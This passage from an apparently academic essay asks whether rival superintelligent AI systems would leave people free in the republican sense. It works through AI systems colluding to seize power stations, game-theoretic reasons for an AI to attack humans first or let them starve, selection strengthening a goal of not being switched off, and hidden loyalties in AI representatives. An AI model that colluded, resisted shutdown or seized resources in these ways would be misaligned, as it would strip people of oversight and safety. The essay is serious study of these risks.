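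The systems could also combine, though Song thinks they cannot, because systems with different designs and training would disagree about who founded their order, who may suspend its rules, whose interpretation of the rules counts and who has the final say. Greater intelligence would give them more sophisticated arguments but would not settle these questions. Song supports this with Christian List and Pettit's mathematical result about group judgments.

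Suppose three AI systems are deciding whether to seize the power stations. They agree that they should do so only if people have lost their right to the stations and the seizure would succeed.

| | Have people lost their right? | Would it succeed? | Seize them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System 2 | Yes | No | No |
| System 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

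Each system is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects what follows from them. List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure can always give consistent answers while accepting every consistent set of individual judgments, counting all members equally and treating all the questions alike.

The systems could still act together by giving up one of the theorem's requirements, for example by voting only on whether to seize the power stations, or by letting one system decide. The theorem also concerns procedures that must handle any opinions their members might hold, so it does not show that a particular group will disagree. The slave's three masters could beat him without a formal procedure for making decisions together. Likewise, two AI systems might disagree about nearly everything else and still agree on how to divide the power stations.

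Song's argument also concerns only what AI systems would do as a group. If each system can overpower people on its own, disagreement among the systems protects people only when it leads the others to intervene.

The systems would have a motive to join forces against people. Suppose there are three systems, and everything people own is worth 12 to each of them. A system that tried to take it all would have to fight the other two, but if all three divided it equally, each would gain 4 and nobody would be left to punish them. The risk that one system would make better use of its share and later attack the others could deter them. But systems far more capable than people might be able to guarantee the bargain in ways people would not think of.

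*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* sets out conditions that make collusion easier or harder, which Drexler (2019) first gave in *Reframing Superintelligence*.

| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| If one refuses to join | The others can go ahead | The plan fails |
| Histories and aims | Similar | Different or opposed |
| Communication | Free | Restricted |
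| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | One-off and hard to observe |
| Knowledge of these conditions | Shared | Not shared |

Drexler is thinking of systems that might jointly deceive the people who ask them questions, and he believes designers can easily arrange the conditions in the right-hand column. Without human direction, there would be no designer to arrange them. The balance would also need some of the conditions that make collusion easier, because AI systems can deter one another only if they can see what the others do and respond to it repeatedly. Similarly, hospitals that know what other hospitals pay their nurses can use that information to compete for staff or to hold pay down together.

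Song concedes that one system might need few resources to absorb others by merging with them or learning to imitate them, and that a few organisations with overlapping infrastructure now develop most of the leading systems. Song also leaves open whether current AI systems disagree in the lasting way the argument requires.

If different developers train rival systems on similar material in similar ways, the same event might turn them all hostile at once. As with the three masters, adding more systems would then give people no extra protection.

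### What the republican accounts imply

On the control account, people would remain dependent no matter how long the balance between the AI systems lasted. If B cut off A's income, A could complain to C, but C would act only if it suited C. The slaves in Trinidad could at least complain to an official whose duties the law defined.

The protection would hold if B became hostile, because C would block B, but not if C lost interest. It might also fail if A's own wishes changed. If she joined a movement to switch off all three systems, they would have a common reason to stop her, however bitter their rivalry. Wu notes that the way developers select AI systems may keep strengthening a goal of not being switched off. People would then have the least protection when they tried to end their dependence on the systems.

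Some republicans accept control by agents who make common cause with A, but this would not help here, because the systems do not share her cause. Each would take everything she owns if it could, and stops the others only to keep them from getting it first.

On the procedural account, whether the systems dominate A depends on what restrains them. If each is restrained only by the expectation that its rivals will retaliate when it gains too much, no rule protects A. She has to keep guessing how much each system could get away with, much as a slave has to guess his master's mood. But suppose the systems announce a rule that none of them may take a person's property or punish her for what she says. If everyone knows the rule and the systems reliably enforce it against one another, Lovett's account implies that they do not dominate A in those matters, even though no human made the rule.

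Rivalry between AI systems can produce something like a rule. If the systems had retaliated for fifty years against any of them that harmed a human city, they would all know that such harm brings retaliation. The pattern would then function much like a law, provided it also held when a system could gain by breaking it. But the people it protected would have to know about it too. Brin starts from the premise that people will be unable to follow what AI systems do, and rules that only AI systems could understand would not be common knowledge.

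Effective rules between the systems might also do nothing to protect people. The three could agree that each would govern a third of the world and stay out of the rest. Even if they kept this agreement perfectly, A would be at the mercy of whichever system governed her part.

Lovett's 2010 definition covers only parties in a social relationship, which has a stranger consequence. AI systems powerful enough to ignore people altogether would have no such relationship with them, and so would not dominate them. Cotton's objection about the polluting factory owner is even more serious in this case.

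### Whether any single system dominates people

The best argument that people would be free is that no single AI system could interfere with them. Sparrow objected that a friendly AI could harm people if it wanted to, but none of the three systems could. The Can Do test, which changes one agent's will and holds the others fixed, gives the same result. If any one system turned hostile, the other two would stop it, so none of them would dominate A.

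This argument works only for harms that the rivals would prevent. It fails, for example, if C would not stop B from cutting off A's income. It also does not settle what the systems could do together. On Simpson's Can Do Together test, they have the power to interfere as a group if they would succeed by coordinating, however unlikely they are to try.

Lovett and Pettit would ask whether the systems are a capable team. AI systems that watch one another constantly would presumably have the know-how to get in touch and make a plan. Like the jogger's neighbours, they might still be deterred from making the first proposal if the system that received it was likely to expose them.

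Whistle-blowing of the kind Brin recommends would make it more dangerous for one AI system to propose a conspiracy to another, so it could protect people better than rivalry alone. But a system that rejected the proposal would still need to report it to someone able to act on it. If there were only three systems, it could turn only to the third, which might prefer to join the plan. A conspirator would have far more reason to worry if there were thirty, because the system could turn to many others.

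### Mechanisms and agents

People might avoid this problem if the systems had no wills at all. Simpson raises the possibility in an aside: "Perhaps machines may become sources of unintentional protection." If something protects a person without intending to, she does not need its permission to act as she likes. For example, the sea may protect islanders from invaders, and they do not have to please it to stay protected.

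Someone can usually switch a machine off or reprogramme it, so the people it protects depend on that person. This objection would not apply here, since no human directs the systems. But the systems would probably not be mere mechanisms.

Pettit says that a system is an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal across some range of circumstances, guided by how it represents its surroundings. This definition doesn't require constant success, consciousness or a human body. An AI system that could recognise a rival's attack and find a way to stop it in many different situations would easily qualify, so on this view the AI systems that protect people could also dominate them.

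Even a much less flexible system might be able to dominate people, since Pettit thinks agents that only follow ready-made plans can do so. An AI system with a fixed set of responses could therefore dominate A if one of those responses was cutting off her electricity and the system could do it whenever it chose.

On his view, an AI system that could black out a city, but did not represent itself as able to, would not yet dominate the residents. This exception probably won't help much, because a system that deters its rivals needs to represent its own abilities fairly accurately.

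Simpson says that Pettit's older test for personal agency was whether others can talk to an agent and engage with it to mutual benefit, which requires the agent's attitudes to be reliably consistent. A system could be very good at defeating its rivals and still fail this test, so the older test makes it easier to deny that a powerful AI system is an agent of the kind republicans worry about.

Unintentional protection faces a dilemma. A system that can respond to whatever a resourceful rival tries is probably an agent, while a system with one simple response may fail as soon as the rival finds a way around it. Some simple barriers do hold against clever attackers. Good encryption, for example, might protect A's private messages without anyone having to defend them. It is harder to think of a mechanism that could protect her home or food supply from three superintelligent systems.

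If all the systems were mechanisms, including those that threaten A, nobody would dominate her, because only agents can dominate. This would be true even if the systems were as likely to kill her as before. She would be like someone living beside a volcano, in danger but not dominated. Republicans can accept this, because they do not claim that domination is the only danger people face, but A's freedom from domination would then be little reassurance. Similarly, if Sparrow is right to doubt that a machine that cannot want to harm people would be an agent, that machine would not be a master either.

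### If only people can be superiors

Sparrow says that freedom requires a kind of equality that pets lack. Kolodny also objects to inferiority, but on his view, as Pettit reports it, only human beings can be anyone's superior. No AI system could therefore be A's superior, whether it ruled alone or had rivals.

Kolodny's reasons for this limit do not clearly exclude AI systems. His point about category mistakes applies to collectives, but an AI system might be an individual, and might talk to A, give her orders and expect her to be grateful. He also traces people's dislike of inferiority to the pecking orders of other social animals. An AI system has no such ancestry, but the people who had to obey it do, and they might resent it as they would a human superior. So Kolodny could extend his account to AI systems without changing it much. If he did not, he could still object that people were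 subject to what he calls "alien power", though he finds that complaint less compelling than one about inferiority.

A balance among AI systems could also make some people inferior to others. Suppose each system relied on a few favoured humans to manage its dealings with everyone else. A would have reason to seek their favour, and some would probably enjoy the attention. She could then complain that she had human superiors, even though no human gave the systems orders.

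## Proposals that would give people some control over the balance between AI systems

People who depend on rival AI systems would be in a stronger position if they could influence those systems. They might have something to trade that the systems would keep seeking. They might direct powerful systems of their own, or each have an AI representative that challenged other systems on request. Any of these arrangements could give A a check of her own, but it might only give her protector a better reason to help.

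### Rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. Their aim is to protect people from systems that are about as capable as humans and have goals people don't share. Salib and Goldstein don't argue that AI systems deserve these rights.

An AI system is now its owner's property. A company that finds its system pursuing goals of its own has good reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the government would probably help if the system resisted. The system therefore has good reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein treat this as a game in which each side can either attack the other, by trying to disable it permanently, or ignore it.

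| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI ignores people | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AI does better by attacking, whatever people do. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if they attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't. People are in the same position, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects people to destroy it if they can.

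People might instead promise not to switch the AI off, while still making it work for them. In the paper's example, an AI that obeys then gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI does better by obeying than by going to war, which would give it 1,000, but this peace is fragile. People must give the AI more than 1,000 to make obeying worthwhile, and keep more than 3,000 themselves, or they would do better to leave it alone. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division could meet both conditions. The AI would also doubt the promise, since people lose something by keeping it. And if people became kinder and stopped exploiting the AI, it would gain by attacking them.

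Trade is more promising because both sides gain from it. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could make either side pay if it cheated. No court could enforce a promise not to start a war, since the winner might destroy the courts. Salib and Goldstein expect both sides to stay at peace so that they can keep trading. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, which is more than it could have gained by a surprise attack.

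This comparison leaves out the danger that the other side will attack first. Suppose lasting trade is worth V to the AI, and p is the chance that people will keep the peace. If any attack would come at the start, the AI does better to trade only when

p > 1,000/(V − 4,000).

When V is 5,001, the AI has to be 99.9% sure that people won't attack, but it only has to be 17% sure when V is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein accept that war is still a possible equilibrium even with trade, but they think granting the rights would help by showing the AI that people mean to cooperate.

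The AI also has to be patient. If it gives each trade a weight of δ relative to the one before, all future trades together are worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. An AI that traded daily could discount the future by nearly 20% a year and still meet this condition, but one that traded once a year could not discount it by even 0.1%. No number of trades would be enough for an AI with a δ below 0.9994, although Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just require more trades.

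### When people have little to trade

Salib and Goldstein concede that their proposal stops protecting people once people have nothing to offer. People could sell resources such as computers, but only until the AI systems had bought them all. After that, peace would depend on the value of human work.

They argue that this work could stay valuable even if AI systems were better at everything. Their example is a lawyer who can do her own tax return in half an hour, while her accountant needs an hour. The lawyer earns $1,000 an hour from clients and the accountant charges $300, so hiring the accountant saves the lawyer $200. Similarly, an AI that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible might pay people to maintain its computers so that it could use all its computing power to find primes.

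Whether an AI would gain by hiring people depends on what it is short of. People don't need computer chips to live, so an AI short of chips could gain by hiring people. An AI short of energy might prefer to take the energy that people need for food and heating. Salib and Goldstein admit that it would then have a strong incentive to let people starve.

The accountant's case shows that hiring someone can be better than doing the work oneself. For peace, hiring her must also be better than taking what she lives on. Suppose a worker saves an AI computing time worth 2 a day, but the land and electricity that keep her alive would be worth 5 a day to it. The AI would rather hire her than do the work itself, but it would be at least 3 a day better off without her, before counting the cost of getting rid of her.

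That loss may be large. In another of the paper's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have a 50% chance of winning the rest. War is then worth 40% to each side, so both would do better with any division that gives each of them more than that. But if the AI had a 90% chance of winning, war would be worth 72% to the AI and 8% to people. They could still agree on peace, but people might have to accept as little as 9% of the resources, so the prospect of a destructive war can keep people alive without giving them much say over how they live.

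Where several AI systems compete, trade could also give them a reason to protect people from one another. In the earlier example, rivals let one system clear a village because each would have lost 1 by intervening and only 0.5 by letting it happen. If each rival also earned 1 from trading with the villagers, it would lose 1.5 by letting it happen, so it would intervene. The villagers would then be in a similar position to the farmers whose business the merchants needed.

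People would control part of this check, since they could refuse to trade. But one person's refusal would barely affect an AI, so they would have to organise a boycott. Like workers protected by competition between employers, they would lose this power if nobody wanted what they sold.

Property rights would add a second check by giving AI systems something to lose. Courts could fine a system or bar it from some kinds of business. Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AI systems to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight, and requiring them to report how they use their computing power. A could then take a system to court even if the system had no interest in trading with her. But the court's power would still depend on AI systems wanting to keep their property and go on trading with someone, and if they no longer did, A could win her case and get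 nothing.

### Spreading access to powerful AI

Giving AI systems rights would leave them pursuing their own goals. People could instead keep command of the systems and make sure that no small group commands too many of them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues for this as a way to stop a few people from using AI to seize a country.

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to obey. A ruler whose army and civil service consisted of obedient AI systems would no longer need these people's support. The report also warns that developers could build systems with hidden loyalties, or that a few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves.

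Forethought therefore wants several independent groups to have access to powerful AI, but different groups for different abilities.

| Ability | Who would have access |
|---|---|
| Military | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing them |
| Hacking and defence against it | At first, only people who protect critical systems |
| AI research | The developer's employees and auditors |
| Strategic planning | Usually the public, and otherwise a mix of employees, auditors, political parties and foreign governments |

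The report also recommends that armies buy AI systems from more than one supplier, and that no one be able to direct enough of these systems to stage a coup. This limit may be demanding, since past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions.

Under this plan, officials, companies and auditors would direct most of the powerful systems. A would not direct any of the military ones, but she could vote for some of the people who did. Her position would be much like that of a citizen protected by police and courts, and it would depend just as much on whether she and other citizens could really control those officials. Forethought admits that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power, though it thinks some of them, such as government oversight, could not be removed by any single person.

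A more radical version would give everyone an AI system nearly as powerful as the best. A would then have a check she could use without asking an official, but people who wanted to cause a disaster would also have such a system.

As with the three masters, the danger depends largely on whether people need one another's help to do harm. A coup may become harder as more groups gain the power to resist it. But if a system could design a deadly virus that nobody could stop, each additional user would add to the danger. If each user had a 1 in 100,000 chance of releasing such a virus in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be about 0.01% with ten users and nearly 10% with 10,000.

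Better defences might reduce the danger, but they would have to work against every new weapon AI systems could invent. Users might also tell their systems to build more powerful ones, so an equal distribution would not stay equal for long. To prevent all this, someone would need to monitor how people used their computers and workshops, and have enough power to stop them. The public might then have weaker systems that could make oppression harder, as privately owned guns can, but could not defeat the people in charge.

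A republican would object to one person or a small group controlling the most powerful AI, even if they treated everyone well, because everyone else would still have a master. One argument for such control is that it would be safer, since a ruler with no rivals would have little to fear and nothing to gain by mistreating anyone, and might become more generous over time. Still, spreading access too widely can be so dangerous that people might reasonably choose to be less free. Forethought's plan tries to avoid both domination and the dangers of wide access by deciding access separately for each AI ability.

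### An AI representative for each person

A might need only an AI system that can argue for her, rather than one that can fight. If another system cut off her income because she criticised it, her AI representative could gather evidence, bring a complaint and appeal if the complaint failed.

Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram have proposed something close to this. In a passage that Hamilton (2025) quotes in *Digital Domination*, they say that citizens should be able to contest automated decisions "by appeal to another automated system or to a human authority". But an automated system that hears appeals is more like a judge than a lawyer. A representative would take A's side and follow her instructions, which would also distinguish it from the Protector of Slaves and a child's guardian.

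The controls people already have over AI are much weaker. Hamilton mentions the "Not Interested" button on social media and Apple's option to ask an app not to track its user. Both let people express a preference, but neither provides an advocate to argue with the company for them.

It isn't obvious that A could control a representative far more capable than she is. People do control lawyers who know more law than they do, and they can ask another lawyer for a second opinion. They can also see some of the results. If A tells her representative to get her income back, she will know whether the money has arrived.

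Other results are harder to judge. Suppose A is owed $10,000 and her representative advises her to accept $6,000, saying she would probably lose in court. She can refuse, but she can't tell whether the advice is good. If the representative is very persuasive, she may approve whatever it has already decided. In Pettit's terms, she would have influence over the representative, since it needs her approval, but she might not be directing it.

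A second AI system could check the advice, preferably one from a different developer, because two systems with the same training might make the same mistake or share a hidden loyalty to the company that made them. A could also limit what her representative could do without her, for example by forbidding it to settle a case or make promises on her behalf. These limits would protect her from some bad decisions but slow the representative down, which could matter in a dispute between AI systems.

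### If the developer can alter the representative

A's control would be worth much less if the developer could change her representative without her permission. Like Pettit's doorkeeper, the developer might let her bring a thousand complaints, but only because it had chosen not to stop her. It might also supply representatives to millions of people, including her opponents, and could then weaken all those representatives with a single update.

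Some of the safeguards that Forethought proposes against hidden loyalties would help. Developers could record a digital fingerprint of a system after training and keep it in several safe places. Anyone could later compare the system with its fingerprint to find out whether someone had tampered with it. But the fingerprint cannot show that the system was loyal to begin with, so Forethought also recommends audits by independent experts with access to the system's internal workings, its training data and ideally the code used to train it. Audits may still miss a well-hidden loyalty, especially if the developer knows much more than the auditors about hiding one.

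A would depend on these auditors too. She might share control over them if they worked for a public body that answered to voters. If the developer chose and paid them, she would have another protector she couldn't direct.

Even a perfectly loyal representative needs somewhere to take its complaints. If the system that cut off A's income could ignore every court, no argument, however good, would restore that income. Representatives might then have to act together, for example by organising a boycott. They would be good at this because they could find out within seconds how many other people were willing to join. They could also quickly supply the shared knowledge that, for Lovett and Pettit, makes resistance to a government possible.

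The same ability could also be dangerous. If each of the jogger's hostile neighbours had a representative that could safely sound out the others and agree on a plan, the neighbours could become a capable team almost at once, which would make Simpson's dilemma much harder to escape. To protect minorities, representatives would have to help people resist the powerful but refuse to help them gang up on the weak, so someone would have to decide which was which. The more often a representative refused its owner's instructions, the less control she would have over it.

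### Public power over AI companies

Hamilton argues that individual controls are not enough. He thinks the algorithms that choose advertisements and social media posts already dominate people, because the companies behind the algorithms can influence what people think and do without having to answer to them. In his view, people also need political institutions that can hold these companies to account.

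Hamilton's examples vary in strength. In one, a man shopping online for an engagement ring hides his browsing so that advertisements won't give away the surprise. Hamilton compares him to a slave who flatters his master. But Hamilton also accepts Pettit's view that interference involves a more or less intentional attempt to make someone's options worse, and nobody is trying to spoil the proposal. It is also doubtful that a simple advertising algorithm is an agent that could dominate anyone, rather than a tool that helps a company do so.

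His political examples are more convincing. Myanmar's military used Facebook to incite hatred against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and the company could choose whether to block the posts. Before an election in Turkey, Elon Musk agreed to the government's demands to censor some content on X. The people affected had no authority over executives in another country. OpenAI stopped a man from using ChatGPT to run a chatbot as a candidate for mayor. The decision may have been sensible, but a private company had in effect decided whether the candidacy could go ahead.

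Hamilton considers the reply that people can leave a platform. Some services are so widespread that people would lose a lot by avoiding them. And someone who deletes her accounts still has to live under the politicians and laws that other users vote for. The second point also applies to AI representatives. Even if A's representative were completely loyal, she could suffer from decisions made by people whose representatives had misled them.

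He would give users more information about algorithms and more power to override them, and create institutions that reach across borders, with the European Union as a model. The other proposals lack this cross-border reach, which matters because A's vote gives her no control over a developer abroad, and Forethought warns that whoever seized the country leading in AI might go on to control the rest of the world. But each person would have only a tiny share of control over a body with authority over every major developer, which is also the difficulty with Linger's authority above states.

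### What each proposal would have to show

Neither republican account would be satisfied merely by evidence that people would be safer. Each would ask for something more.

| Proposal | What the control account requires | What the procedural account requires |
|---|---|---|
| Rights for AI systems | People can together change the systems' rights and duties, and the systems cannot simply refuse | Courts reliably enforce the systems' duties, even towards people with nothing to trade |
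| Spreading access | Everyone exposed to the systems' power shares control over those who direct them | Known rules limit everyone with access, including heads of state and company executives |
| AI representatives | Each person can direct, check and replace her own, and its complaints can change decisions | Known rules stop developers from altering representatives, and other systems obey the rulings in their cases |

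The procedural account is easier to satisfy in one respect, because A wouldn't need a representative if the rules protected her without one. But the rules would still have to bind the most powerful AI systems. Lovett could accept rules that only other AI systems could enforce, as long as the enforcement was reliable. On the control account, people would also need some way to keep those systems enforcing the rules if the systems wanted to stop. Sparrow doubts that people could force a superintelligence to do anything, so people would probably have to secure that power before anyone built one.
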